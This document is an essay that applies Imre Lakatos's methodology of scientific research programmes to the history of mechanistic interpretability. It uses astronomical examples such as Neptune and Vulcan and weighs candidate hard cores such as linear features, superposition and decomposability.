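# Mechanistic interpretability as a Lakatosian research programme

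## Lakatos's method and the basic ideas of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research. Researchers try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by breaking it into parts that a person can understand and working out how those parts affect one another. The field took shape around 2020, first with networks that classify images and soon afterwards with language models. Researchers have more than once changed their view of what the parts are. They began with single neurons, the smallest computing units in a network. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers moved on to units extracted with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, and then to diagrams of how such units influence one another.

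That history may be the ordinary growth of a young science, in which each difficulty shows researchers where to go next. Or the field may have started from a mistaken idea about networks and patched it whenever the evidence contradicted it.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) developed a method for telling these two kinds of history apart. He left Hungary after Soviet troops crushed the 1956 uprising and became Professor of Logic at the London School of Economics (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*, 2016). His main statement of the method is a long 1970 essay, *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, published in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a volume he edited with Alan Musgrave. A second essay, from 1971, applies the method to the writing of history and is included in his collected papers, *The methodology of scientific research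 programmes* (Lakatos, 1978).

### The hard core and its protective belt

Lakatos started from a problem in the work of Karl Popper, in whose department he taught. Popper held that a theory is scientific if its defenders can say in advance what observation would refute it, and that honest scientists give the theory up once that observation is made. The history of astronomy doesn't fit this rule well. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against the farther ones over a year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but nobody detected the shift until 1838. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that astronomers had by then long treated the moving Earth as an established fact. Either several generations of astronomers were irrational or Popper's rule is too strict.

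Logic gave those astronomers some room. Write H for the central claims of a theory, A for the auxiliary assumptions that a scientist needs in order to get a prediction out of it, and O for the prediction. Then a failed test has this form:

- If H and A are both true, O will happen.
- O does not happen.
- So H and A are not both true.

The argument doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation are a good example of H. On their own, they imply nothing about what an astronomer will see tonight. To predict that, the astronomer also needs assumptions about the number of planets, their masses and positions, how the atmosphere bends light, and how reliable the telescope is. Any of these assumptions may be wrong.

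Lakatos turned this freedom into a description of how science works. On his view, we should judge a *research programme*, which is a series of theories that share some central claims and a plan for developing them. The central claims are the *hard core*. The *protective belt* is the set of auxiliary assumptions around the core, which researchers adjust or replace when a prediction fails. The *negative heuristic* is the rule that they must always blame the belt and never the core. In the 1970 essay, Lakatos stresses that a hard core is protected because the people working on the programme decide to protect it, not because of anything in the claims themselves. The core forms slowly, by trial and error.

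The belt includes the theories behind the measurements. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of the weight of hydrogen. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.5. Prout's followers answered that the samples were impure and spent decades improving methods of purification, with only partial success. One leading chemist declared the theory baseless in 1860. Ernest Rutherford's school of physicists explained the discrepancy after 1910. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom that behave alike in chemical reactions, so no chemical method could have separated them. Prout's followers had been right to blame the measurements, though they misunderstood the problem for most of a century.

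A programme also needs guidance on what to do next, which Lakatos called the *positive heuristic* and described as a "partially articulated set of suggestions or hints" for changing the belt. His example in the 1970 essay is the order in which Newton worked. Newton first treated the Sun as a fixed point and its single planet as a point moving round it. That model breaks his third law, under which the planet must also pull on the Sun, so in the next model both bodies turn about a common centre of gravity. Then came several planets attracted by the Sun but not by each other, followed by planets with size, spinning planets, planets that pull on one another, and finally planets that bulge. No awkward observation forced the early steps. Newton knew that each model was false when he built it, and knew roughly what would replace it.

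Researchers with a plan like this can set aside many anomalies, the results that their current theory does not account for. Lakatos thought it rational for them to list these results and continue working in the order the plan sets out. On his account, a preoccupation with anomalies is often a sign that the plan no longer gives researchers new ideas to pursue.

### Progress, degeneration and three kinds of ad hoc repair

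If scientists could always protect the core, a bad programme could go on forever, so Lakatos put conditions on changes to the belt. He considered a series of theories, each of which alters the belt of the one before and keeps whatever the earlier theory explained correctly. The series makes *theoretical progress* if each theory predicts some fact that its predecessor did not, and *empirical progress* if observation confirms some of those predictions. A programme that makes both kinds of progress is *progressive*. Otherwise it is *degenerating*, because its theories either change only to accommodate what other people have already found or make new predictions that fail.

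Lakatos wanted theoretical progress at every step, since anyone can check immediately whether a change predicts something new. Confirmation can take years, and he asked for it only "every now and then". Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory and a short stretch of a comet's path to calculate when the comet would return, but died before it did.

The opposite case, in Lakatos's eyes, was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society, and that socialist states would have no conflicts of interest with each other. When Russia had its revolution, and later quarrelled with China, they produced explanations afterwards. (Lakatos had been a Stalinist official in Hungary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wanted a standard by which Soviet Marxism would not count as science. The example should carry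 less weight than the ones from physics.)

Scientists have long used the phrase *ad hoc* for a repair they distrust. Lakatos separated three complaints that hide behind it, and numbered them.

A change is ad hoc₁ if it has no new content, meaning that it fits the awkward result but implies nothing else that anyone could check. Molière mocked such explanations in a play whose doctors say that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Lakatos's example is Galileo's idea that bodies on Earth naturally move in circles, which ruled out nothing that the older theories had allowed.

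A change is ad hoc₂ if it makes new predictions but none of them comes true. In 1924 Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed a theory of light in which energy is conserved only on average, not in each event. The theory was bold and easy to test, but experiments refuted every new prediction it made.

The remaining complaint is that a change is ad hoc₃, meaning that it does not come out of the programme's positive heuristic. This complaint is less obvious because it can apply even when the change's predictions succeed. In 1900, Max Planck found a formula for the radiation of a hot body that agreed very well with measurement, yet he was unhappy with it and thought it arbitrary. A follower of Popper would have to attribute his unhappiness to mood. In the 1971 essay, Lakatos treats it as sound judgement, because Planck had a formula that worked but no underlying idea that led to it.

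Lakatos gives a logical reason for insisting on this further condition even when the predictions come true. Without it, a theorist could add to any failing theory an unrelated claim that happens to be testable and true, and the enlarged theory would count as progressive. Preventing this requires a closer connection between the addition and the rest of the theory. Lakatos also had a practical worry, which came from the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl had argued that much of social psychology consisted of small adjustments that each had some statistical support but together achieved nothing.

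This is the hardest of the three tests to apply fairly. To say that a change followed from the plan, one must know what the plan was before the change, and a vague enough plan will fit any change. "Look for better units", for example, would cover nearly everything interpretability researchers could do. The test is useful only where someone wrote down beforehand, in fair detail, what the next step should be and why.

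### Neptune and Vulcan

Lakatos illustrated the method with an invented story about a planet that strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian physicist blames an unseen second planet. When telescopes do not show it, the physicist suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it. When a satellite finds no dust, the physicist suggests that a magnetic field upset the satellite's instruments. Two real cases from astronomy show the method more clearly, because the same man made the same repair in both.

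By the 1840s, Uranus was plainly off the course that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws and the pull of the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge, working separately, supposed that an unknown planet farther out was disturbing it, and used the disturbance to calculate where that planet should be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle pointed the Berlin observatory's telescope at the spot Le Verrier had named and found Neptune within one degree of it.

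In 1859 Le Verrier reported an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement, but Le Verrier found a remainder of 38 seconds of arc per century, which later astronomers put at about 43. (A second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree.) He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor soon claimed to have seen a small planet cross the Sun, and astronomers named it Vulcan. They searched for it for half a century, mainly during total eclipses, when the sky near the Sun goes dark. A few observers reported sightings, but nobody could repeat them. By 1908 eclipse photographs had ruled out any body big enough to explain the remainder.

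Le Verrier's two repairs both left Newton's laws alone and changed an item in the belt, the list of bodies in the solar system. Both followed the programme's positive heuristic, in which a disturbed orbit is a reason to look for a disturbing mass. Both also predicted where astronomers would find a planet that nobody had seen. So when Le Verrier made them, neither was ad hoc by the first or third of Lakatos's tests. Observation then confirmed the prediction about Neptune, and the programme made empirical progress, but the prediction about Vulcan was never confirmed, and that repair became ad hoc₂.

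So nobody can tell from the form of a repair whether it is a good one. Newtonian astronomers kept the core of their theory and added an unseen planet both times, which led to their greatest success with Neptune and one of their plainest failures with Vulcan. Finding Neptune took one night at the telescope, while the question of Vulcan took about fifty years to settle.

Astronomers kept Newton's laws despite the failure, and Lakatos thought they were right to do so. Mercury's orbit remained one anomaly among several until November 1915, when Albert Einstein showed that general relativity yields the missing 43 seconds with no extra planet. People started to call the orbit a refutation of Newton only after that. In Lakatos's view, an anomaly normally becomes decisive in hindsight, once a rival programme explains it.

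### What counts as a novel fact

Every verdict so far has depended on the word "new", which can be understood in more than one way. In the 1970 essay, Lakatos began with a demanding sense, in which a novel fact is one that earlier knowledge made improbable or even ruled out. If someone sees one white swan, concludes that all swans are white, and then finds more white swans, Lakatos would not call that progress. Novelty also depends on the rival programmes, because a prediction counts for little if they make it too.

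Astronomers had known about the unexplained part of Mercury's precession for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it. If this standard counts only facts that were unknown when the theory was proposed, general relativity should get no credit for the explanation. Yet most physicists thought, and still think, that it was among the best evidence for the theory.

Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos in London, proposed a remedy in 1973, and Lakatos accepted it in a paper they wrote together. Under the amended rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a known fact also counts as novel if the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it. Novelty then depends on what the theorist used to build the theory, not on when the fact was discovered. John Worrall, another philosopher at the London School of Economics, applied the same idea to free parameters. If a scientist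 uses a measurement to set a free parameter of a theory, that measurement does not count as a success for the theory.

A lesser-known proposal shows what the rule is good for. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might not weaken exactly with the square of the distance. Suppose the force falls off as 1/rⁿ, with n slightly larger than 2. The perihelion of a nearly circular orbit then advances by about π(n − 2) radians on each trip round the Sun. For n = 2.00000016 this comes to roughly 0.10 seconds of arc per trip. Mercury makes about 415 trips in a century, and 415 times 0.104 is 43. Hall's law therefore gives the observed figure as precisely as Einstein's theory does. But Hall had picked the exponent in order to get it. Einstein's theory contains no number that one could turn up or down until Mercury came out right. On Zahar's rule the same 43 seconds count for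 Einstein and do nothing for Hall. (Hall's law did imply further things, for instance about the Moon, and there it failed.)

The choice of standard can also change the verdict on a theory, given the same evidence. If a novel fact has to be unknown beforehand, general relativity had made only theoretical progress by the end of 1915, because it predicted how much the Sun bends starlight but nobody had yet measured this. Its empirical progress began in 1919, when British expeditions photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun. If the fact only has to be unused in building the theory, general relativity was already progressive in November 1915, because it explained the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

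Applying Zahar's rule requires knowing how a theory came about, and the historical record can be untidy. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso worked out that an earlier version of the theory gives only 18 seconds for Mercury, and Einstein later listed that shortfall among his reasons for abandoning the version. He therefore used Mercury to help reject a candidate, even though no one tuned the final equations to it. Whether this counts as "use" in Zahar's sense is open to argument. I think the final theory still deserves credit for Mercury, but less than the textbook story suggests.

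Lakatos also made a more generous and riskier concession. Johann Balmer had found a formula for the lines in the spectrum of hydrogen long before Bohr's model of the atom implied it. Strictly, Balmer had established only that the lines obey the formula. Bohr claimed that the differences between an electron's energy levels obey it, and Lakatos was willing to treat this as a new fact, provided that Bohr's programme proved itself in other ways. This condition is essential because without it, supporters of any programme could redescribe old results in its vocabulary and count each one as a discovery.

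### How firm a verdict is

Lakatos thought that research programmes could not be judged quickly, because a young one may need protection from an established rival for years before it produces anything new, and a degenerating one can recover. In the 1971 essay he asks only that each side's successes and failures be kept on public record at all times. On his account, the objective reason to end a programme is that a rival explains what it explained and also predicts more. Degeneration alone is not sufficient.

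An early use of the method supported the caution but somewhat damaged the method's reputation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the episode an own goal. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the attempt to explain group differences in intelligence scores by environment was degenerating, while the attempt to explain them by heredity was doing better. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen steeply from one generation to the next within the same populations, which heredity could not explain.

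Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend raised a more general objection. If the verdict "degenerating" obliges scientists to leave a programme, the method would have ended programmes that later recovered, and it would be as harsh as Popper's. If the verdict obliges nobody to do anything, the method is hard to distinguish from having no rules. Lakatos replied that the method is for appraisal, not advice, and as far as anyone can tell from the letters between the two men, he never developed this reply much further. The objection is serious for anyone who hopes to use a Lakatosian verdict to decide which laboratory to fund. It is less damaging when the question is whether past changes in a field were progress, because answering that requires only appraisal.

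Lakatos's method can also mislead historians. He wrote what he called rational reconstructions, accounts of how a programme would have developed if its researchers had followed its logic, and then compared them with what had happened, which could be quite different. In the main text of his 1970 essay, Lakatos writes that Prout knew anomalies abounded and blamed them on impure samples. In a footnote, he admits that the real Prout denied having any anomalies and gave the atomic weight of chlorine as exactly 36. A reconstruction may credit a programme with a strategy that none of its members held, and it is honest only if the historian points out where this has happened.

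### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training nudges the weights, over a very large number of examples, towards values that give better outputs. Because no engineer chooses the weights individually, people can build a network that works without knowing how it works.

The calculation runs in steps called *layers*. A layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list. In many layers each number in the output belongs to one *neuron*, and a simple neuron computes

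activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are that neuron's weights and b is a constant. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. (Many recent networks use a smoother curve in place of the sharp cut at zero.) The resulting number is the neuron's *activation*. All the activations in a layer, written out as a list, form an *activation vector*.

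Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this vector, computes something, and adds the result back in. Some layers, called attention layers, carry information from one token to another; others contain the neurons. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the residual stream has 768 numbers for each token, and each of the network's twelve blocks has 3,072 neurons. Because layers only add to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the initial vector and every layer's output, so researchers can ask what each layer contributed.

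A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and a vector of 768 numbers is likewise an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions. A *direction* in such a space is an arrow of length one. The *dot product* of an activation vector and a direction measures how far the vector extends along that direction. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results.

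Shrink the residual stream to two numbers for an example. Suppose that the direction f = (0.6, 0.8) stands for "this text is French" and that g = (0.8, −0.6) stands for "this text is formal". On some sentence the activation vector is a = (4.6, 2.8). Then

a · f = 4.6 × 0.6 + 2.8 × 0.8 = 2.76 + 2.24 = 5,

a · g = 4.6 × 0.8 − 2.8 × 0.6 = 3.68 − 1.68 = 2.

The sentence scores 5 for French and 2 for formality, and a = 5f + 2g. A second sentence gives the vector (4, −3). Its reading along f is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so it is not French, and its reading along g is 5, so it is very formal. The first of the two numbers hardly changes between the sentences, going from 4.6 to 4, because the information about language lies in a combination of both numbers. Since f and g are perpendicular, the amount of one does not affect the reading of the other.

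A neuron performs the same operation. It takes the dot product of its inputs with its weights, then adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. The dot product measures the input's component along one direction in the layer that feeds the neuron, scaled by the length of the weight vector.

Researchers call properties such as "French" and "formal" *features*, meaning properties of the input that they take a network to represent. They disagree about the exact definition. Some mean properties that a human could name, while others mean whatever units the network computes with, nameable or not, and the two may not coincide. A *circuit* is a set of features together with the weights that connect them and carry out some computation. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described a car-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. The neuron takes its input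 from neurons in the previous layer that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights favour windows near the top of the image patch and wheels near the bottom, so researchers can read from the weights how it combines these parts to detect a car.

Another neuron in the same network, however, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call a neuron like this *polysemantic* because it has several seemingly unrelated meanings. Such neurons make it hard to explain a network neuron by neuron, because we can't tell from a neuron's activation which of its meanings is present. One proposed explanation, superposition, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

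Mechanistic interpretability aims to work out, from a network's weights and activations, the steps by which it turns input into output, somewhat as an engineer might reconstruct a program's source code from the finished file. Behavioural tests can show that a network translates well or gives wrong answers about medicine. Interpretability researchers want to know which internal parts produced those answers, and they hope to predict what the network would do on untested inputs. Networks are unusually well suited to this kind of study because researchers can inspect and change any weight or activation and then run the network again, whereas a neuroscientist can record from only a small fraction of the cells in a brain.

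Lakatos's tests apply to that last possibility. Suppose a researcher finds the direction f by comparing activations on French and English sentences. By Zahar's rule, it is not a novel fact that f separates these sentences, because the researcher used them to find f. But if the network itself uses f, adding 5f to the residual stream in the middle of an English sentence should make the model more likely to continue in French. The experiment takes a few minutes and can fail, because nothing in the search for f guaranteed this result.

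## Setting up the reconstruction: candidate hard cores and how to test them

Scientists rarely announce a hard core, so a historian has to infer it from what they write and how they respond to disappointing results. For mechanistic interpretability, the natural starting point is a March 2020 essay in which researchers at OpenAI stated their commitments openly.

### The claims of "Zoom In"

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks, with most of their examples from InceptionV1, the image classifier with the car-detecting neuron:

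- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning combinations of the neurons in a layer, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks, a property called universality.

Olah and colleagues described the claims as "deliberately speculative" and compared them with some that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both a separate entity and a building block, and that cells form freely, as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two claims but not the third. Olah and colleagues thought it worth stating a strong version of their view even if some of it also proved wrong.

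They also meant the claims in two ways, as descriptions of networks and as advice on how to think about them. The difference matters for a Lakatosian because a researcher who comes to doubt that networks really consist of features can still think that looking for features is the best way to work. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, quotes the philosopher John Watkins making the same point about metaphysical doctrines in general.

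It is fairly clear what would count against a claim about a single feature. To show that certain neurons detect curves, the team looked at the images that activated them most, tested them on artificial curves, and rotated images until one neuron stopped firing and its neighbour started. The team also worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves, then wrote a set of weights by hand that largely reproduced the method. Any of these checks could have failed, for example by showing that the neurons respond to a texture that often accompanies curves, or to a second, unrelated kind of image. The team admitted that it could not rule out rare responses to unrelated images.

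Claims about circuits can be tested even more sharply, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. But a failed prediction would refute only the account of that particular circuit. A researcher could always reply that someone had misread it, so the general claim that networks consist of understandable features and circuits would survive, as Lakatos would expect of a claim in the hard core.

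The essay already contained an awkward result, the polysemantic neuron. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine one at a time. Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge but did not treat them as evidence against features. They had defined a feature as a direction, so a polysemantic neuron could be a poor choice of direction. They hoped either to "unfold" a network's polysemantic neurons into pure features or to train networks that had no such neurons.

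The founders were more relaxed about universality. They called their evidence anecdotal, as it consisted mainly of curve detectors and one other type of simple detector found in several image classifiers. They wrote that its failure would not be "completely fatal" to research on circuits, unlike the failure of the other two claims, but that researchers would then have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society. So in 2020 the founders had already come about as close as scientists do to declaring a hard core, by ranking their claims according to how much the work depended on them.

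### Four proposals for the hard core

The ranking does not determine what the hard core contains, because the claim about features combines several ideas. Someone could accept that networks have understandable parts but deny that those parts are directions. There are at least four reasonable proposals for the core.

The fullest proposal combines linear representation, superposition and decomposability. It commits researchers to the claims that features are directions that combine by addition, that networks store more features than they have dimensions, and that a trained network splits into understandable parts that together explain what it does. The best reason for the proposal is that sparse autoencoders, the field's main instrument in the years after 2022, make little sense without all three. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.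 Using a sum assumes linear representation, giving the dictionary more entries than the space has dimensions assumes superposition, and expecting people to understand the entries assumes decomposability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make part of this point in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they warn that users of the method commit themselves to sparse, linear features, whether or not they notice. But researchers may keep an assumption only as long as they use the instrument that depends on it. If they would readily replace both, the assumption belongs in the protective belt.

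A smaller proposal keeps only decomposability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field by the type of explanation it seeks. The explanation must concern the network itself and not the product built around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace causes step by step from input to output, and be open to refutation. They don't mention directions or superposition in this definition, or commit to a general view of how networks represent features.

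They do think the field needs one conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its weak form, it holds that people can understand most of what matters to the behaviour of a system such as a neural network. A network may use concepts that people lack. People may be able to learn some of these with effort, but others might be permanently beyond them. If much of the network's behaviour depends on these "alien concepts", mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the conjecture is true, and ask others to prove or refute it.

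A claim is a good candidate for a hard core if researchers must assume it before they start and nobody has yet established it. But the conjecture supports only the part of decomposability that says networks can be understood, and not the part that says this can be done by dividing them into parts. People might instead understand a network through general laws about how training shapes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that a disproof should lead researchers to reconsider their direction, so they have not decided to protect the conjecture in the way Lakatos describes.

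Another proposal traces the core to fields much older than interpretability. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that interpretability researchers took nearly all their concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. The borrowed concepts include the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, that representations can overlap and add linearly, and that abstract ones build on simpler ones. The methods are also similar. Neuroscientists were looking for the stimuli that best excite a neuron by 1959, and they burn, cool or stimulate parts of brains much as interpretability researchers switch off parts of networks. Both fields have celebrated the same kind of discovery, with neuroscientists reporting a "Jennifer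 Aniston" neuron in 2005 and interpretability researchers reporting a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network in 2021.

The remaining possibility is that there is no core and the field is a toolkit. The best reason to think so is that the field's founders, Olah and colleagues, wrote in 2020 that interpretability researchers did not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. Researchers with different beliefs also share tools easily, and the idea behind sparse autoencoders came from neuroscience. If the toolkit view is right, it makes no sense to call the field progressive or degenerating, and we can only ask whether each tool is useful. That view is the default if no claim behaves like a core.

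### A precedent from neuroscience

Researchers in a neighbouring field, who use artificial networks as models of the brain, have already reconstructed their own work in this way. Critics argued that the networks are false as models of human vision and should be dropped, because certain small alterations to an image fool the networks but not people. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) replied in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* that this conclusion follows only on Popper's view of science. On Lakatos's view, the failure refutes one kind of model and shows what the next kind needs.

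Their stated core is that the brain's computations, representations, ways of learning and built-in biases are "best understood via modeling" in artificial networks. Researchers define each network by its architecture, the statistics of its inputs, its training objective and its learning rule. The belt contains the hypotheses that specify these four items, for example that a network trained to classify photographs is a good model of human vision. Over about a decade, researchers replaced almost every part of that example. They added backward and sideways connections, and found that networks could match brain activity equally well without millions of labelled pictures.

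Doerig and colleagues distinguish a third category, the toolbox, from the core and belt. It includes the software for building networks and the methods for comparing them with brains. One method tests whether pairs of images that produce similar activity in a network also do so in a brain region. The category is also useful for interpretability, because researchers can improve a tool without changing any of their beliefs about networks.

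They judge the programme "highly progressive", and some of the evidence for this is strong. In one study they describe, researchers took the late layers of a network trained to classify objects and reduced them to a few main axes. Cells in the part of the macaque brain that recognises objects lined up with these axes, which revealed a pattern in areas where nobody had found a clear one before.

Other parts of the case are weaker. Some critics say that artificial networks cannot manipulate symbols as people do. Doerig and colleagues answer partly by citing theorems that networks can in principle approximate any function. But such theorems rule out no finding about the brain, so by Lakatos's standard that answer alone is ad hoc₁. The core is also easy to protect, because it is a claim about the best way to study brains and not directly about brains. And the people judging the programme work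 in it. An interpretability researcher who copied their approach could write "networks are best understood by taking them apart" into the core, and no result would count against it.

### Sharkey's two waves and Shai's objection

Sharkey tells the history of interpretability using the ideas of Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. For Kuhn, a paradigm is a community's shared concepts, methods and standards. Researchers use it to solve puzzles until the unsolved ones pile up and cause a crisis. They then voice discontent and argue about fundamentals, and eventually settle on a new paradigm. In 2020, Olah and colleagues said that their field resembled Kuhn's picture of a science before its first paradigm. Sharkey disagrees, arguing that the field inherited a paradigm from neuroscience, and divides its history into smaller paradigms, or waves, within the inherited one.

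The first wave ran from about 2012 to 2021. Many people then doubted that networks contained any structure worth finding, so finding any was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons led to a crisis. A second wave began in 2022, when a study of superposition in very small networks prompted researchers to look for ways to separate overlapping features, and they took up sparse autoencoders. Sharkey thought this wave was also in crisis by 2025. Its unsolved anomalies included the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature, and sparse autoencoders had given mixed results on practical tasks. Sharkey suggested that a third wave might grow out of parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations.

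In a comment under the essay, the researcher Adam Shai questioned how new this was. Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's explanation of the new method's assumptions, and the result could describe what researchers were already doing. Shai asked why, if the two descriptions are interchangeable, splitting weights should be fundamentally different from splitting activations. Shai also asked what a working researcher should do differently if the field does have a paradigm, and suspected that people who call it pre-paradigmatic may only mean that it doesn't have a good one yet.

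Sharkey replied that the essay had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a new wave. The method was meant to solve the second wave's anomalies, so it would naturally resemble that wave, though it might clear up some confusion about words like "feature" and "circuit". Sharkey largely conceded on the practical question, saying that the label might not affect what anyone should do and that people who see the field as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

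Shai's objection is a good one, and it is hard to answer using Kuhn's scheme. A paradigm includes concepts, methods and standards. Any two approaches will share some of these and differ in others, so whether the difference amounts to a new paradigm depends on which of them one stresses.

### What changes when Lakatos replaces Kuhn

Under Lakatos's method, the disagreement depends on which of the programme's claims parameter decomposition keeps. Sharkey writes that it rejects features as the fundamental unit and replaces them with mechanisms. Parameter decomposition belongs to a rival programme if the hard core includes the claim that features are directions. If the hard core is only the claim that networks can be decomposed, Shai is right and parameter decomposition is another change to the protective belt.

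A Lakatosian reading also changes what counts as evidence for a crisis. Sharkey relies partly on a feeling that researchers have become more willing to question fundamentals. Kuhn treats such willingness as a symptom of crisis, but Lakatos would assign it to the psychology of scientists. He complained that Kuhn had made paradigm change a kind of religious conversion, beyond the reach of reason.

*String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009) points out that Lakatos's rules can justify either leaving a programme or staying with it. So a Lakatosian cannot infer from the discontent of 2025 that anyone ought to leave. A Lakatosian would instead check whether the latest changes to the programme's protective belt led to any predictions, and whether those predictions came true.

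Interpretability's ancestry in neuroscience affects which predictions count as new. Neuroscientists had described neurons with mixed responses, and had used sparse coding to separate overlapping signals, well before interpretability researchers did either. Interpretability therefore deserves little credit for a prediction that neuroscientists would have made anyway.

But the ancestry explains too little to serve as the hard core. If researchers of the first wave had treated the inherited ideas as fixed, polysemantic neurons should not have troubled them. They did, which Sharkey calls a "curious deviation". The ancestry also doesn't lead everyone to decomposability. Doerig and colleagues draw on the same tradition, but they argue that a network's behaviour can't be reduced to a simple interpretable equation and that one has to run the network to know what it will do. It is better to treat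 the inherited ideas one by one, as claims that the field may or may not protect.

### Three tests of core membership

Lakatos gave no procedure for finding a hard core, but his account of what a core does suggests three tests.

The *blame test* is whether researchers blame something other than the claim when results go wrong, such as the data, the training of the sparse autoencoder or the choice of layer. A claim can pass only if a prediction has failed in a way that could have counted against it, because otherwise researchers have had nothing to protect it from.

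The *removal test* is to look for researchers who dropped the claim but stayed in the same programme. If there are any, the claim was not in the core, since giving up a core means leaving the programme. The test becomes circular if "the same programme" just means "the people who still believe the claim". A better sign that they stayed is that they still work on the same problems, build on the same results and keep the other candidate claims.

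A claim passes the *guidance test* if it generates the research plan, so that someone who believed it would know what to try next. A claim can pass this test without belonging to the hard core. Lakatos suggests summing up Newton's plan as the principle that planets are "essentially gravitating spinning-tops of roughly spherical shape". This principle guided years of work, but Newtonians never held to it rigidly, because planets also have electrical and magnetic properties. Lakatos therefore advises keeping such principles separate from the hard core.

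A claim that passes all three tests belongs to the core. If it guides research but researchers have dropped it and stayed in the programme, it belongs to the positive heuristic. If researchers protect it but it suggests no research, it is closer to a slogan. The tests can give different results for different groups, because a core rests on a decision, and groups may decide differently. If they do, there may be two programmes under one name.

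### A form for judging each shift

Once the core is known, each change to the belt needs the same examination, and it helps to ask the same six questions every time:

1. *Anomaly.* What could the existing theory not account for, and when did people find out?
2. *Change.* What did researchers alter, and what did they leave alone?
3. *Plan.* Did anyone call for this change in writing before it happened? If not, it may be ad hoc₃.
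4. *New predictions.* What did the changed theory imply that the old theory and its rivals did not? If nothing, it is ad hoc₁.
5. *Confirmation.* Which predictions came true, on evidence that nobody had used to build the theory? If none did, it is ad hoc₂.
6. *Cost.* What did researchers lose, and what new problems did they take on?

The vision models that Doerig and colleagues discuss illustrate the form. Networks in which signals run only forwards could not reproduce how brain activity changes in the moments after a picture appears. Researchers added recurrent connections, which carry signals backwards and sideways, without changing the core. This fitted their plan of adding biological detail when a model needs it, and anatomists already knew that brains have such connections. The new networks matched both the later brain activity and behaviour better.

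The match with behaviour is the more valuable result, because the timing of brain activity was the anomaly that the change had to fix. Researchers also trained some recurrent networks directly on brain recordings. By Worrall's rule, a match with those same recordings provides no support, though a match with new recordings would count for more. The change also made the model more complicated.

The problems a method creates deserve their own question because a field can stay busy solving problems of its own making. Lakatos accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap set out to show how facts support scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each solved problem looked like progress, but the problems had less and less to do with the original one. Something similar could happen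 in interpretability. Sparse autoencoders introduced faults of their own, and Sharkey describes a flurry of papers that tried to fix them. Such fixes remove some of the problems the method created, and should not be recorded on the form as new successes.

### How a reconstruction goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to choose the core in hindsight. If a historian defines the core as whichever of interpretability researchers' current beliefs have survived since 2020, then the core has survived every test by definition. Universality shows how to avoid this. If researchers gave it up, a historian could fairly say that it had never been in the core, because Olah and colleagues said in advance that they could do without it. Superposition is a harder case. The 2020 essay describes it as something the team noticed in a circuit for cars and doesn't include it among the three numbered claims, so anyone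 who puts it in the core has to show when researchers began to protect it.

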